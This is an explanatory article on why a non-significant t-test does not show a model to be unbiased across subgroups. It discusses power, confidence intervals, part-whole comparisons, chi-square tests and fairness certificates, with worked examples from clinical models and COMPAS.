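# Does a non-significant one-sample t-test show that a model is unbiased across subgroups?

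## The claim and the statistics behind it

A fairness audit checks whether a machine-learning model performs as well for some people as for others. The auditor sorts test cases with known answers into subgroups by a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or age band, then scores the model on each subgroup using a measure such as accuracy. The gap is the subgroup's score minus a comparison score, often the model's overall score across all test cases. A negative gap means the model performs worse for that subgroup.

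Even a model that works equally well for every subgroup will usually show some gaps in testing, because chance affects the results from any limited set of test cases. Auditors therefore often run a significance test to judge whether chance alone could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one they observed. They go wrong when they take a non-significant result to show that the model is unbiased.

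In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need readmission, and its overall accuracy is 83%. The test data include 50 patients over the age of 80, and the model is right about 39 of them, or 78%, which is 5 percentage points below the overall figure. An auditor runs a one-sample t-test on this gap and obtains a p-value of 0.40. Because this is far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, the auditor reports that the model is unbiased with respect to age.

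"Unbiased" here means that the model's true scores on the chosen measure are equal across subgroups. A true score covers all the patients the model might be used on, not only those in the test data. Fairness involves more than equal scores, and *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing models while protecting private data, treats such group comparisons as one definition among many.

Published audits contain the same inference, though often with other tests. In *Predicting 3-month prognosis of cerebral venous thrombosis*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that forecasts recovery from a rare form of stroke. They used regression to check whether its performance varied with age, sex or treatment. Every p-value exceeded 0.05 (0.420 for sex), and they called the model "consistent and unbiased". In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that predicts sudden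 deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. It gave advance warning of 83% of these events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. With only 99 events in the study, the 26-percentage-point difference had a p-value of 0.07, and they wrote that the model "exhibited fairness".

### The t statistic and the p-value

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, the statement that the test can reject. In most audits, the null hypothesis is that the true gap is exactly zero. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), for instance, treats certifying a model as a test of zero disparity in every group. In the hospital case, the null hypothesis is that the model's true accuracy for patients over 80 is 83%.

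The one-sample t-test measures how far the data lie from that statement:

t = (sample mean − reference value) / (s / √n)

The sample mean is the subgroup's average score, which is 0.78 if each correct prediction counts as 1 and each error as 0. The reference value is the number under test, here the overall score of 0.83. The sample standard deviation, s, measures how widely the individual scores spread around their mean. Here s is 0.418, and the number of cases, n, is 50. Dividing s by √n gives the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample mean strays from the true mean by chance. Here it is 0.059, or about 6 percentage points. So t = (0.78 − 0.83) / 0.059, or about −0.85, which means the observed gap is a little smaller than one standard error.

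The auditor then compares t with the values that chance would produce if the null hypothesis were true. Those values follow the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, according to *T TEST*, a manual page from NIST, the US standards agency. With 50 cases and a cut-off of 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis when t is above about 2.01 or below about −2.01. The page's worked example tests 50 randomly generated numbers, with a mean of −0.008, against a reference value of 0.3. The result is a t of −3.06 and a p-value of 0.004, so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

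The p-value expresses the same comparison as a probability. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the chance of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the null hypothesis. In the hospital case, a p-value of 0.40 means that if the model were 83% accurate for patients over 80, about 40 in every 100 audits of this size would yield a t at least as far from zero, in either direction. The result is non-significant, meaning that the p-value is above the chosen cut-off and the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

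Sample size enters the formula through √n, so a larger sample can make the same gap significant. If the model had been right about 390 of 500 patients over 80, the gap would still be −5 points, but t would be about −2.7 and the p-value about 0.007, and the auditor would report a significant shortfall.

### Two kinds of error, power and the confidence interval

A significance test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which leads the auditor to report a gap that doesn't exist. The cut-off is there to limit this error. In 100 audits of subgroups with no true gap, a cut-off of 0.05 produces about five false alarms. A type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, as when a model does serve patients over 80 worse but the test result is non-significant. The 0.05 cut-off does not limit this second error, and a stricter cut-off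 makes it more likely.

Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a gap of a stated size is real. A test with 80% power against a 10-point gap will, on average, detect such a gap in four audits out of five. A test that reliably detects a 20-point gap may have little chance of detecting a 5-point one. Power is generally low when subgroups are small.

A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of significant or non-significant because it gives a range of gap sizes. For the 50 patients over 80, the interval at the usual 95% level runs from about −17 to +7 percentage points. The 95% means that, over repeated samples, the method produces intervals that contain the true gap 95% of the time, not that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

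### What a p-value of 0.40 leaves open

An auditor can also test gaps other than zero. Greenland and colleagues explain that one can keep the data fixed and test other effect sizes, and that the 95% confidence interval is the set of sizes with p-values above 0.05. The table shows the results of such tests for the invented hospital case.

| True gap under test (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|
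| +5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.40 |
| −5 | 1.00 |
| −10 | 0.40 |
| −15 | 0.10 |
| −20 | 0.01 |

A cut-off of 0.05 rules out only the last row. The data fit a 10-point shortfall exactly as well as they fit no gap, and they fit a 5-point shortfall better than either. By the same reasoning, an auditor who takes p = 0.40 as support for a gap of zero would have to accept that the model is 10 points less accurate for patients over 80.

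The table also shows why a p-value cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Only one of the six rows can be correct, so their probabilities could not add up to more than 1, but the p-values add up to about 2. Greenland and colleagues illustrate the mistake with the same figure, noting that many readers take a p-value of 0.40 to mean that the null hypothesis has a 40% chance of being true. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability of that hypothesis. To calculate the probability that the gap is zero, the auditor would need a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each gap size was before the data came in, and the t formula does not include one.

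*The ASA Statement on p-Values* says that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. The American Statistical Association approved the statement in January 2016, after months of drafting with a group of experts who held sharply different views. It appears with an account of that process by Wasserstein and Lazar.

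*Beyond "non-significant" results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that one exists but the sample is too small or too variable to reveal it. The paper recommends equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is too small to matter. For fairness audits, *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how audits of clinical risk models fail, adds a third possibility, that the auditor examined the wrong features. The t-test output looks the same in all three cases.

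A large p-value can also arise because the test's other assumptions, such as random sampling, are violated, or because results are reported selectively. Selective reporting usually favours significant results, but Greenland and colleagues point out that it can favour non-significant ones when a study's funder has a stake in the null hypothesis, and they cite studies that found more non-significant results in such publications. A developer that audits its own model has this kind of stake.

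### The argument from "negative" trials

Medical statisticians described this problem long before anyone audited a machine-learning model. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a note in the *British Medical Journal*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial showed the treatments to be equally good. They argued that such trials had usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference, and that most trials were too small to show more.

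The first piece of evidence was a review of 71 trials with p-values above 0.1. Only 30% of them had enough patients for 90% power to detect even a 50% difference in how well the two treatments worked. A similar sample of trials from 1988 was no better. Most of the trials therefore had more than a 10% chance of missing a difference that large if it existed, but these figures don't show how many did miss one.

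The second was a trial comparing two treatments, octreotide and sclerotherapy, for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators reported a calculation that called for 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of finding it significant. A test with the usual cut-off gives a significant result just as often when there is no difference, so the trial could barely distinguish the two situations. The investigators nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

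Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, is the most telling of the three cases because later analysis found a benefit that most single trials had missed. Only five of 24 trials of this class of treatment found a statistically significant effect, but pooling the trials showed a highly significant 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland blame the run of non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognised the drug's value. Greenland and colleagues show that studies can be significant together even when none is significant alone, since five studies with a p-value of 0.10 each give a combined p-value of 0.01.

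Altman and Bland wrote that it is usually reasonable to withhold a new treatment until positive evidence supports it. But they doubted that a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing about a possible harm to the public, and they asked for an estimate of the size of the association, not just a p-value. A gap in a model's performance is more like the second case, since people in the subgroup are harmed if the gap is real and the audit misses it.

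### How often researchers make the mistake

The warning has had limited effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding, published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that the effect did not exist (95% confidence interval 76% to 85%). Only about 5% discussed in any detail the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

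The 81% depends on some generous coding. Where an article contained several relevant statements, the researchers picked the most revealing one, and they counted phrases such as "the groups were similar" as misreadings. Two independent coders agreed only 79% of the time on whether a statement was a misreading. A stricter count, limited to articles that claimed the effect was absent in the population and not just in the sample, is still 58%. Earlier surveys of psychology journals, using different methods, found between 38% and 72%. *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, which covered 137 non-significant findings from 2015, reported the highest of these figures. Its reanalysis found strong evidence for the null hypothesis in fewer than 5% of the findings, so the data seldom supported claims that an effect was absent.

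Leading medical journals do only slightly better. *A review of high impact journals found that misinterpretation of non-statistically significant...* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) covered 50 randomised trials with non-significant main results, all published after the American Statistical Association's statement. In 28 of them the abstract concluded that the treatments did not differ, and only one abstract acknowledged uncertainty. One example in the review is ORBITA, a trial in 230 patients that compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure. Patients who had the real procedure gained 16.6 seconds more exercise time than those who had the placebo (p = 0.20), and the abstract said that the procedure did no better than placebo. But the confidence interval ran from a loss of 9 seconds to a gain of 42, which included the 30-second gain the trial was designed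 to detect.

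## What a one-sample t-test against the overall score measures

The auditor in the hospital example ran a one-sample t-test on 50 patients. Another auditor could score the model separately for five age bands and run the same test on the five scores. Both would report a one-sample t-test against the overall score, but the results would mean different things because the data points differ. The first is a case-level test, in which each data point is one case from a single subgroup and n is the number of cases in it. The second is a subgroup-level test, in which each data point is the score of a whole subgroup and n is the number of subgroups.

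Auditors also run the test on numbers other than subgroup scores. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of language models for library reference services, trained classifiers to guess a user's demographic group from the model's answers. Each classifier produced five accuracy figures, and a one-sample t-test compared their mean with the accuracy of random guessing. The sample size was therefore 5, although the figures came from 2,500 responses. The paper calls its protocol "a necessary first screen for demographic bias" and doesn't treat it as a sufficient test.

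### When the data points are subgroup scores

The null hypothesis of a subgroup-level test is that the average gap is zero, with every subgroup weighted equally. It can be true even when the gaps are large, if the positive and negative ones cancel out. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes the same problem in research that replaces human respondents with simulated ones, where a synthetic sample can match the population mean and still be wrong for every subgroup.

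The table compares two invented models. Each has one subgroup with 90% of the test cases and four subgroups with 2.5% each. Gaps are in percentage points.

| | Share of cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 90% | +0.1 | 0 |
| Subgroup 2 | 2.5% | −0.9 | −20 |
| Subgroup 3 | 2.5% | −0.9 | +10 |
| Subgroup 4 | 2.5% | −0.9 | +5 |
| Subgroup 5 | 2.5% | −0.9 | +5 |
| Average gap | | −0.7 | 0 |
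| Standard error | | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| t | | −3.5 | 0 |
| p-value | | 0.025 | 1 |

The test gives a significant result for Model A, even though its accuracy differs by only one percentage point between the best and worst subgroups. Model B is 20 points less accurate for one subgroup than it is overall, yet its result is non-significant, with a p-value of 1, the highest possible.

The spread of the gaps also matters because it increases the standard error, so the more unequal the scores are, the harder it is to reject the null hypothesis. With five subgroups, t must be above 2.78 or below -2.78. Model A reaches that threshold with an average gap of about 0.6 points, but Model B would need a gap of almost 15.

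Suppose one of the small subgroups has a shortfall, three others have no gap, and the large subgroup is just far enough above the overall score to offset the shortfall. Then t is about −0.97 and the p-value about 0.39, whether the shortfall is 2 points or 40. A bigger shortfall increases the average gap and the standard error in the same proportion, so t doesn't change, and a subgroup-level test can't detect this pattern however large the shortfall is.

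The formula also doesn't include the number of cases in each subgroup. Model B therefore gets a p-value of 1 whether its small subgroups contain 25 people each or 25,000, even though a 20-point gap could plausibly be chance with 25 people but not with 25,000. A subgroup with 2.5% of the cases counts as much as one with 90%.

When subgroups don't overlap and together include every test case, the overall accuracy is the average of their accuracies weighted by size, so the gaps weighted by size add up to zero. If the subgroups are also equal in size, the unweighted average gap that the t-test uses is zero too, and t is zero however large the gaps are. For example, an auditor comparing equal numbers of men and women could never reject the null hypothesis. The unweighted average differs from zero only when larger subgroups tend to score higher or lower than smaller ones, which is why Model A failed.

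Published scores show the cancellation. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) evaluated a model that predicts deaths in a US intensive care unit. They measured its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. The AUC was 0.89 overall, 0.89 for White patients, 0.86 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.97 for Hispanic patients and 0.90 for the rest. They did not run a t-test on the subgroup scores, but comparing these five scores with the overall AUC would give a t of about 0.9 and a p-value of about 0.43. The high score for Hispanic patients, who make up 3% of the data, more than offsets the low score for Black patients. Roller and colleagues also compared pairs of subgroups directly, by repeatedly resampling the cases, and found that the model performed significantly better for White patients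 than for Black patients.

For measures that are not averages over cases, gains and losses cancel only approximately. One such measure is F1, which combines how many of the model's alarms are right with how many of the true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The overall F1 is still a weighted average of the subgroups' values, but each subgroup's weight is the denominator of its F1 fraction, which depends on the model's errors as well as on subgroup size. In a second task in the same paper, sorting emergency patients by urgency, the F1 for the most urgent category was 0.34 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.26 for women. The gaps of +0.07 and −0.08 almost cancel, so a subgroup-level t-test on them would give a p-value of 0.96. The overall AUC depends even less directly on the subgroups' values, because it also includes comparisons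 between patients from different subgroups.

The t-test also assumes that its data points are independent. An audit that scores the model by sex, by ethnicity and by age band counts each person three times, so the same lucky or unlucky predictions enter several scores. In some datasets, subgroups overlap even within one characteristic. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which one comment may mention both Christianity and Judaism and so belong to both groups. Even when subgroups don't overlap, their gaps are not fully independent, because each gap is measured from the same overall score.

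### When the data points are cases in one subgroup

A case-level test avoids this cancellation between subgroups, because it examines one at a time. It has a different problem: the overall score includes the subgroup's own cases, so the auditor is comparing a part with a whole that contains it. Let w be the subgroup's share of the test cases, and let "the rest" be everyone outside it. For a measure such as accuracy,

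overall score = w × subgroup score + (1 − w) × score of the rest

Subtracting this from the subgroup score gives

gap from overall = (1 − w) × gap from the rest

The overall score includes the subgroup, so a subgroup with 40% of the cases that scores 10 points below everyone else is only 6 points below the overall score. White patients make up 71% of the intensive care data that Roller and colleagues used, so a 10-point difference in accuracy between them and everyone else would put them only 2.9 points from the overall accuracy. It therefore isn't very informative that the AUC for White patients equals the overall figure. *An Algorithm to Classify Real-World Ambulatory Status From a Wearable Device* compared an AUC of 0.8166 for White men aged 31 to 65 with 0.8339 for the whole cohort, which included them, and reported no significant difference.

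The shrinkage also affects any fixed limit on the gap. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the overall rate. A group containing half of the people who did not reoffend would be flagged only if its rate were more than 10 points above everyone else's, whereas a group containing 5% of them would be flagged at a difference of about 5.3 points.

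A smaller gap need not mean a weaker test, provided that the standard error shrinks to match. In a one-sample t-test it does not. The test treats the overall score as a fixed number that has nothing to do with the sample, but the two scores move together: when the model happens to do well on the subgroup's cases, the overall score rises too. If individual scores have the same variance σ² in the subgroup and in the rest, and the subgroup has n of the N test cases, then

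variance of the gap = σ²/n + σ²/N − 2σ²/N = (1 − w) × σ²/n

The first two terms are the variances of the subgroup score and the overall score, and the third accounts for their covariance. The one-sample test uses only σ²/n, so its standard error is too large and its t statistic is √(1 − w) times the correct value. An auditor who adds the overall score's variance but leaves out the third term overestimates the standard error even more.

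| Subgroup's share of cases | A 10-point gap from the rest appears as | t as a fraction of its correct value | False alarms with a 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 points | 0.97 | 4.4% |
| 20% | 8 points | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| 40% | 6 points | 0.77 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5 points | 0.71 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1 point | 0.32 | almost none |

The last column is calculated for large samples. The smaller t statistic that pushes the rate below 5% also makes the test miss more real gaps.

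This error can change an audit's conclusion. In another invented example, a model is right about 312 of 400 women (78%) and 504 of 600 men (84%), so its overall accuracy is 81.6%. A one-sample t-test of the women's results against 81.6% gives a t of −1.74 and a p-value of 0.08, and the auditor reports no significant gap. A two-sample test of women against men on the same predictions gives a t of −2.35 and a p-value of 0.02.

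For a small subgroup the correction hardly matters. If the 50 patients over 80 in the hospital example were part of a test set of 1,000, the correction would change t from about −0.85 to −0.87. The problem there is the small sample, which a better comparison group would not fix.

Survey statisticians have long made this adjustment. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests school pupils across the United States, often compares a state with the nation or a city with its state. Its technical documentation, NAEP's *t Test for Partly Overlapping Groups* (2009), requires a standard error that allows for the overlap:

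standard error of the difference = √(S²(whole) + (1 − 2w) × S²(part))

Here S(whole) and S(part) are the standard errors of the two scores. With equal variances this reduces to the formula above. Madansky, in *Part-Whole Comparisons of Means*, derives the variance in another way, by writing the gap from the whole as (1 − w) times the gap from the rest. He shows that the two versions agree for the population but not exactly for samples, and he prefers his own because NAEP's gives a larger standard error and so finds fewer differences. (He was writing for the company that sells the software with his version.)

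His approach also shows that a correct test against the overall score gives the same t statistic as an ordinary two-sample test against the rest, because the factor (1 − w) multiplies both the gap and its standard error and so cancels. Madansky seems to have missed this when he warns against using the test for parts that exceed 90% of the whole. He reasons that t approaches infinity because the denominator approaches zero, but the numerator approaches zero faster.

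Comparing a subgroup with the overall score can therefore be valid if the test accounts for the overlap between them. Cherian and Candès make this comparison with a variance formula that includes the overlap. When the variances are equal, their formula also reduces to (1 − w) × σ²/n. Their main method resamples the test data many times and recalculates both scores each time, which accounts for the correlation between them.

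### Comparing a subgroup with everyone else

Both kinds of comparison are common. *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024) lists comparison with the total population as the basis of several fairness measures, and comparison with everyone outside the group as typical when a characteristic has only two values. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring fairness, reports the difference between the best and worst subgroups by default, but can instead report the largest gap from the overall score. In an example from its documentation, a model selects 80% of five women and 40% of five men, so the overall selection rate is 0.6. The default setting gives a difference of 0.4, while the other would give 0.2.

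For one subgroup, the simplest choice is a two-sample test against everyone else. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, built this comparison into two prototype auditing tools. For example, the tools compare Asian men with everyone who is not an Asian man. This uses all the test cases and, unlike a comparison with the overall score, doesn't shrink the gap by including the subgroup on both sides.

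*meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses a narrower comparison group. It compares each subgroup only with people who differ from it on every characteristic that defines it. Sutariya and Petersen point out that testing every pair of subgroups requires a very large number of tests, and that it is unclear whether comparing "women" with "young women" means anything. For women under 25, the comparison group is people who are not female and are 25 or over, so the test leaves out women of 25 or over and men under 25. With a single characteristic, this is the same as comparing with everyone else, but with three two-valued characteristics, the test uses only two of the eight combinations.

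If being female and being young each lower a model's accuracy, this design makes the combined effect easier to see. For example, accuracy might be 80% for older men, 75% for older women, 75% for younger men and 70% for younger women, with equal numbers in each group. Younger women would then be 10 points behind older men, but only about 7 points behind everyone else combined.

The design fails when a subgroup and its opposite do equally badly. Suppose the model is 90% accurate for younger women and older men, and 70% accurate for older women and younger men. The toolbox would compare older women with younger men, and younger women with older men, and find no gap in either comparison. Yet the model is 13 points less accurate for older women than for everyone else. An auditor who uses *meval* should therefore look at the scores of the cases that a comparison left out.

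Sutariya and Petersen test these differences with a permutation test. They divide each difference by an estimate of its standard error, then shuffle the group labels many times to check how often chance alone produces a result as large as the observed one. This method works for measures such as AUC, for which the simple t formula doesn't hold. The toolbox then corrects for the number of tests.

### Testing all subgroups at once

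To check whether a model works equally well for everyone, an audit needs to test whether all the subgroup scores are equal. That test should measure how much the scores vary, since the average gap can be zero however much they vary. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that simple estimates of this variation, including the variance between groups, are too high because they include sampling noise. If a model were exactly 83% accurate for every subgroup, and each subgroup had 25 cases, the observed accuracies would still typically differ from 83% by 7 or 8 points. The paper warns that these overestimates may lead developers to give up more accuracy than necessary to make the scores more equal.

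A chi-square test compares the observed variation with the amount that chance would produce. For right-or-wrong predictions and subgroups that don't overlap, the statistic is

χ² = sum over subgroups of (number of cases × gap²) / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the overall accuracy. Squaring the gaps prevents them from cancelling, and the number of cases gives more weight to gaps that rest on more data. When each case has a numerical score instead, such as the size of an error, one-way analysis of variance does the same job by comparing the variation between subgroup means with the variation among cases within subgroups.

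These tests reverse the t-test's results for the two invented models. If Model B has an overall accuracy of 80% and 1,600 test cases, each small subgroup has 40 cases. χ² is then 13.75 and the p-value is 0.008, compared with 1 in the subgroup-level t-test. For Model A, the t-test result was significant, but χ² is 2.25 and the p-value is 0.69 even with 40,000 test cases.

With five subgroups, the auditor compares χ² with a distribution that has four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of subgroups. The weighted gaps must add up to zero, so any four of them determine the fifth. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* does not account for this constraint. Under one of its theorems, a joint test of all the gaps keeps the same distribution, with one degree of freedom per subgroup, when an estimate from the test data replaces the true overall score. That is one degree of freedom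 too many if the subgroups include every case and have equal variances. With two subgroups, a test with a nominal 5% cut-off would reject a model with equal subgroup scores only about 1.4% of the time, and it would miss more real gaps. The paper's simulations set the reference score to a known value of zero, so they could not reveal the problem.

Tang, Xie and Zhu, three of the four researchers behind that paper, later adopted a stricter condition. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) requires the error in the reference score to be negligible compared with ordinary sampling error. An overall score from the same test cases doesn't meet that condition, but one from a much larger separate dataset could.

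Even with these improvements, a non-significant result doesn't prove equality, because the null hypothesis is still that the gaps are exactly zero. If Model B had 800 test cases instead of 1,600 and each subgroup's accuracy stayed the same, the observed 20-point shortfall would remain, but χ² would fall to 6.9 and the p-value would rise to 0.14. The procedure in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* would then issue "a certificate of fairness" despite the shortfall, as it does whenever the p-value is at or above the cut-off.

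*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, ran into the same difficulty even though its comparisons were well chosen. It compared subgroups directly, in pairs, and used only the cases relevant to each error rate. The auditors had decided that gaps under 5 points were too small to matter. The largest gap was well above that limit but not statistically significant, which leaves open whether the system treats the two subgroups differently by an amount the auditors considered material.

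A model can also score equally on the subgroups an auditor tests but unequally on smaller subgroups inside them. In the example where the model does badly on older women and younger men, it is 80% accurate for women, for men, for younger people and for older people. Tests by sex and by age would find no difference even with unlimited data, because the high and low accuracies average out inside each subgroup. Cherian and Candès warn more generally that equal scores across a limited set of subgroups don't rule out substantial disparities among smaller ones.

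The result also depends on the choice of measure. Sutariya and Petersen tested a chest X-ray model and found no significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but they did find a significant gap in specificity for the label "No finding". Specificity here is the share of patients with a disease to whom the model correctly does not give this label. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but a single decision threshold produced different error rates. An audit of AUC alone would have missed that the model wrongly cleared sick patients more often in some racial groups than in others.

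## The case for treating a non-significant result as a pass

An auditor can pass a model on a non-significant result as a rule for making decisions, without claiming to have shown that the model is unbiased. As in a criminal trial, whoever alleges bias should have to prove it, and the audit should clear the model until someone does.

### Why an accusation needs proof

False findings of bias do harm because a developer may withdraw a useful model, or make it less accurate to close a gap that doesn't exist. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, cite research in which firms that expect fairness constraints invest less in accuracy in the settings where better models would matter most. They warn that constraints triggered by unreliable tests may hurt the groups they are meant to protect.

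Chance can easily make an unbiased model look biased in small subgroups. Suppose a model is exactly 83% accurate for every subgroup (an invented figure), and an auditor reports bias whenever a subgroup's observed accuracy is more than 10 points below that. The auditor would wrongly report bias in about 12% of subgroups with 25 test cases, but almost never in subgroups with 1,000.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object to fixed limits for this reason. They compare the shares of people who receive a favourable decision and count a gap as a violation only if it is statistically significant, so the gap required depends on the size of the subgroup. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 members of a subgroup of 10 before the subgroup counts as disadvantaged under their test. If it refuses half of all people,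 it must refuse at least 9.

This rule would prevent conclusions like one in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. White defendants with high risk scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The p-value for the difference was 0.057, but ProPublica still concluded that the score performs differently across racial groups. ProPublica had much stronger evidence for its better-known finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

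The cut-off of a significance test sets how often the test will wrongly flag an unbiased model as biased. Everyone involved knows this rate before the audit begins, and it is roughly the same for small and large subgroups.

### When a pass is informative

Altman and Bland criticized trials that had little chance of finding a difference. Their criticism applies less to an audit if the auditor shows in advance that the test would probably detect any gap large enough to matter.

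In the invented hospital example, suppose the model's true accuracy for patients over 80 is 73%, 10 points below the overall score. A one-sample t-test on 200 of these patients would miss the shortfall 9% of the time, whereas a model with no gap would pass about 95% of the time. A pass is therefore about ten times as likely with no gap as with a 10-point shortfall, so it is real evidence against a shortfall of that size. With 50 patients, the model with the shortfall would pass 74% of the time, so a pass would be very weak evidence.

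Even a pass with 200 patients supports only a limited conclusion. A model with a 5-point shortfall would still pass about 60% of the time. Power also describes a test before the data come in, so even a high-powered test can produce a pass that doesn't rule out the 10-point shortfall the auditor had planned to detect. If the model were right about 155 of the 200 patients, it would pass with a p-value of 0.065, but the 95% confidence interval would run from −11.3 to +0.3 points. High power makes such results uncommon, but the auditor still has to check the interval.

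### A certificate based on non-rejection

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, published in February 2026, uses non-rejection as the basis for a formal certificate. The procedure calculates a confidence region, which extends a confidence interval to several gaps at once, and certifies the model if the region includes a gap of zero for every subgroup.

The method behind the region, empirical likelihood, measures how much one would have to reweight the test cases to make them fit a proposed set of gaps. Each of the n cases starts with a weight of 1/n. The method finds the weights that fit the proposed gaps while staying as close as possible to equal, and then computes

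statistic = −2 × sum over cases of log(n × weight)

The statistic is zero if the data fit the proposed gaps, and it grows as the weights become more unequal. When the proposed gaps are the true ones, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. The confidence region consists of all proposed gaps for which the statistic is below the cut-off.

In the hospital example, each of the 50 patients starts with a weight of 2%. To move the accuracy from 78% to 83%, the method raises the weight of each correct prediction to about 2.13% and lowers that of each error to about 1.55%. If the overall score is treated as known, the statistic is 0.8, far below the cut-off of 3.84. The model would therefore receive a certificate, even though the confidence region for the gap runs from about −18 to +5 percentage points.

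Empirical likelihood doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution, and in the paper's simulations it handled skewed data better than a t-test did. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 cases divided among two, five or ten subgroups, its nominal 95% regions contained the true gaps 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the resampling method of Cherian and Candès. The subgroups averaged about 200 cases or more, so these results provide little evidence about subgroups of 50.

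This coverage rate is also the rate at which a fair model receives a certificate. The simulations did not measure how often an unfair model receives one. A separate simulation measured missed violations for a procedure that flags subgroups whose gaps exceed a tolerance of 0.05. The procedure found 76% of the violations when the true gaps in two subgroups were 0.125 and 0.375 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

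The paper then audits COMPAS on its positive predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who go on to reoffend. It estimates that this share is between 1.8 and 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Because the interval excludes zero, COMPAS would not receive a certificate on this measure.

That result depends on ignoring the chance error in the reoffending rate of white defendants rated higher risk. The paper gives 2,174 as the number of Black and white defendants rated higher risk, but ProPublica's counts show that this is the number of Black defendants alone. Of these, 1,369 reoffended (63.0%), as did 505 of the 854 white defendants rated higher risk (59.1%). The published interval matches a calculation that treats the white defendants' rate as exact. Including the chance error in that rate gives an interval from just below zero to +7.7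 points and a p-value just above 0.05.

COMPAS would then narrowly earn a certificate because the estimate had become less precise. The certificate would also cover only this measure, while the false positive rates for Black and white defendants differ by more than 20 percentage points.

### Why the rule rewards smaller tests

The certificate's guarantee limits how often the audit refuses a fair model. The audit certifies an unfair model with probability 1 − power, which the guarantee does not limit.

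A developer can therefore improve a biased model's chances of passing by testing it on fewer patients. If the hospital's developer tests the model on 25 patients aged over 80 rather than 200, a model with a 10-point shortfall passes the t-test 89% of the time instead of 9%. A model with no gap passes more than 90% of the time in either case, so its developer gains almost nothing by testing more patients. A small test isn't necessarily a deliberate evasion, since data on small subgroups are often hard to collect, but the rule gives developers no reason to try to collect more.

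A model can pass automatically when a subgroup is very small. Ferrara and colleagues describe a "no-power" zone in which no disparity, however extreme, would be significant. If a model refuses 90% of people overall, their test cannot find discrimination against a subgroup with fewer than 35 members. Under the pass rule, such a model could refuse every member of a subgroup of 30 and still be cleared.

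Larger tests can be more likely to flag a fair system if the auditor's null hypothesis is slightly wrong. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated audits of decisions about people in different parts of a city. When the null hypothesis left out legitimate variation between places, the audit flagged 11.0% of fair cities with 400 cases and 21.4% with 1,600. With a correct null hypothesis, the rate stayed near 5%. A developer who expects an imperfect audit therefore has a reason to keep it small, even if the system is fair.

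An overstated standard error has the same effect as a small sample. Huang and Hooker analysed quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois, looking for factors that act as stand-ins for race. The usual formula overstated the uncertainty and flagged none of the insurers, so a rule that treats non-rejection as a pass would have cleared them all. Huang and Hooker's corrected formula gave a significant result for all 34, and 16 of these also exceeded the size limit for a formal flag. The data describe zip codes, not individual customers, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration. They propose a third verdict, "Insufficient Information", for audits that are too small to support a conclusion.

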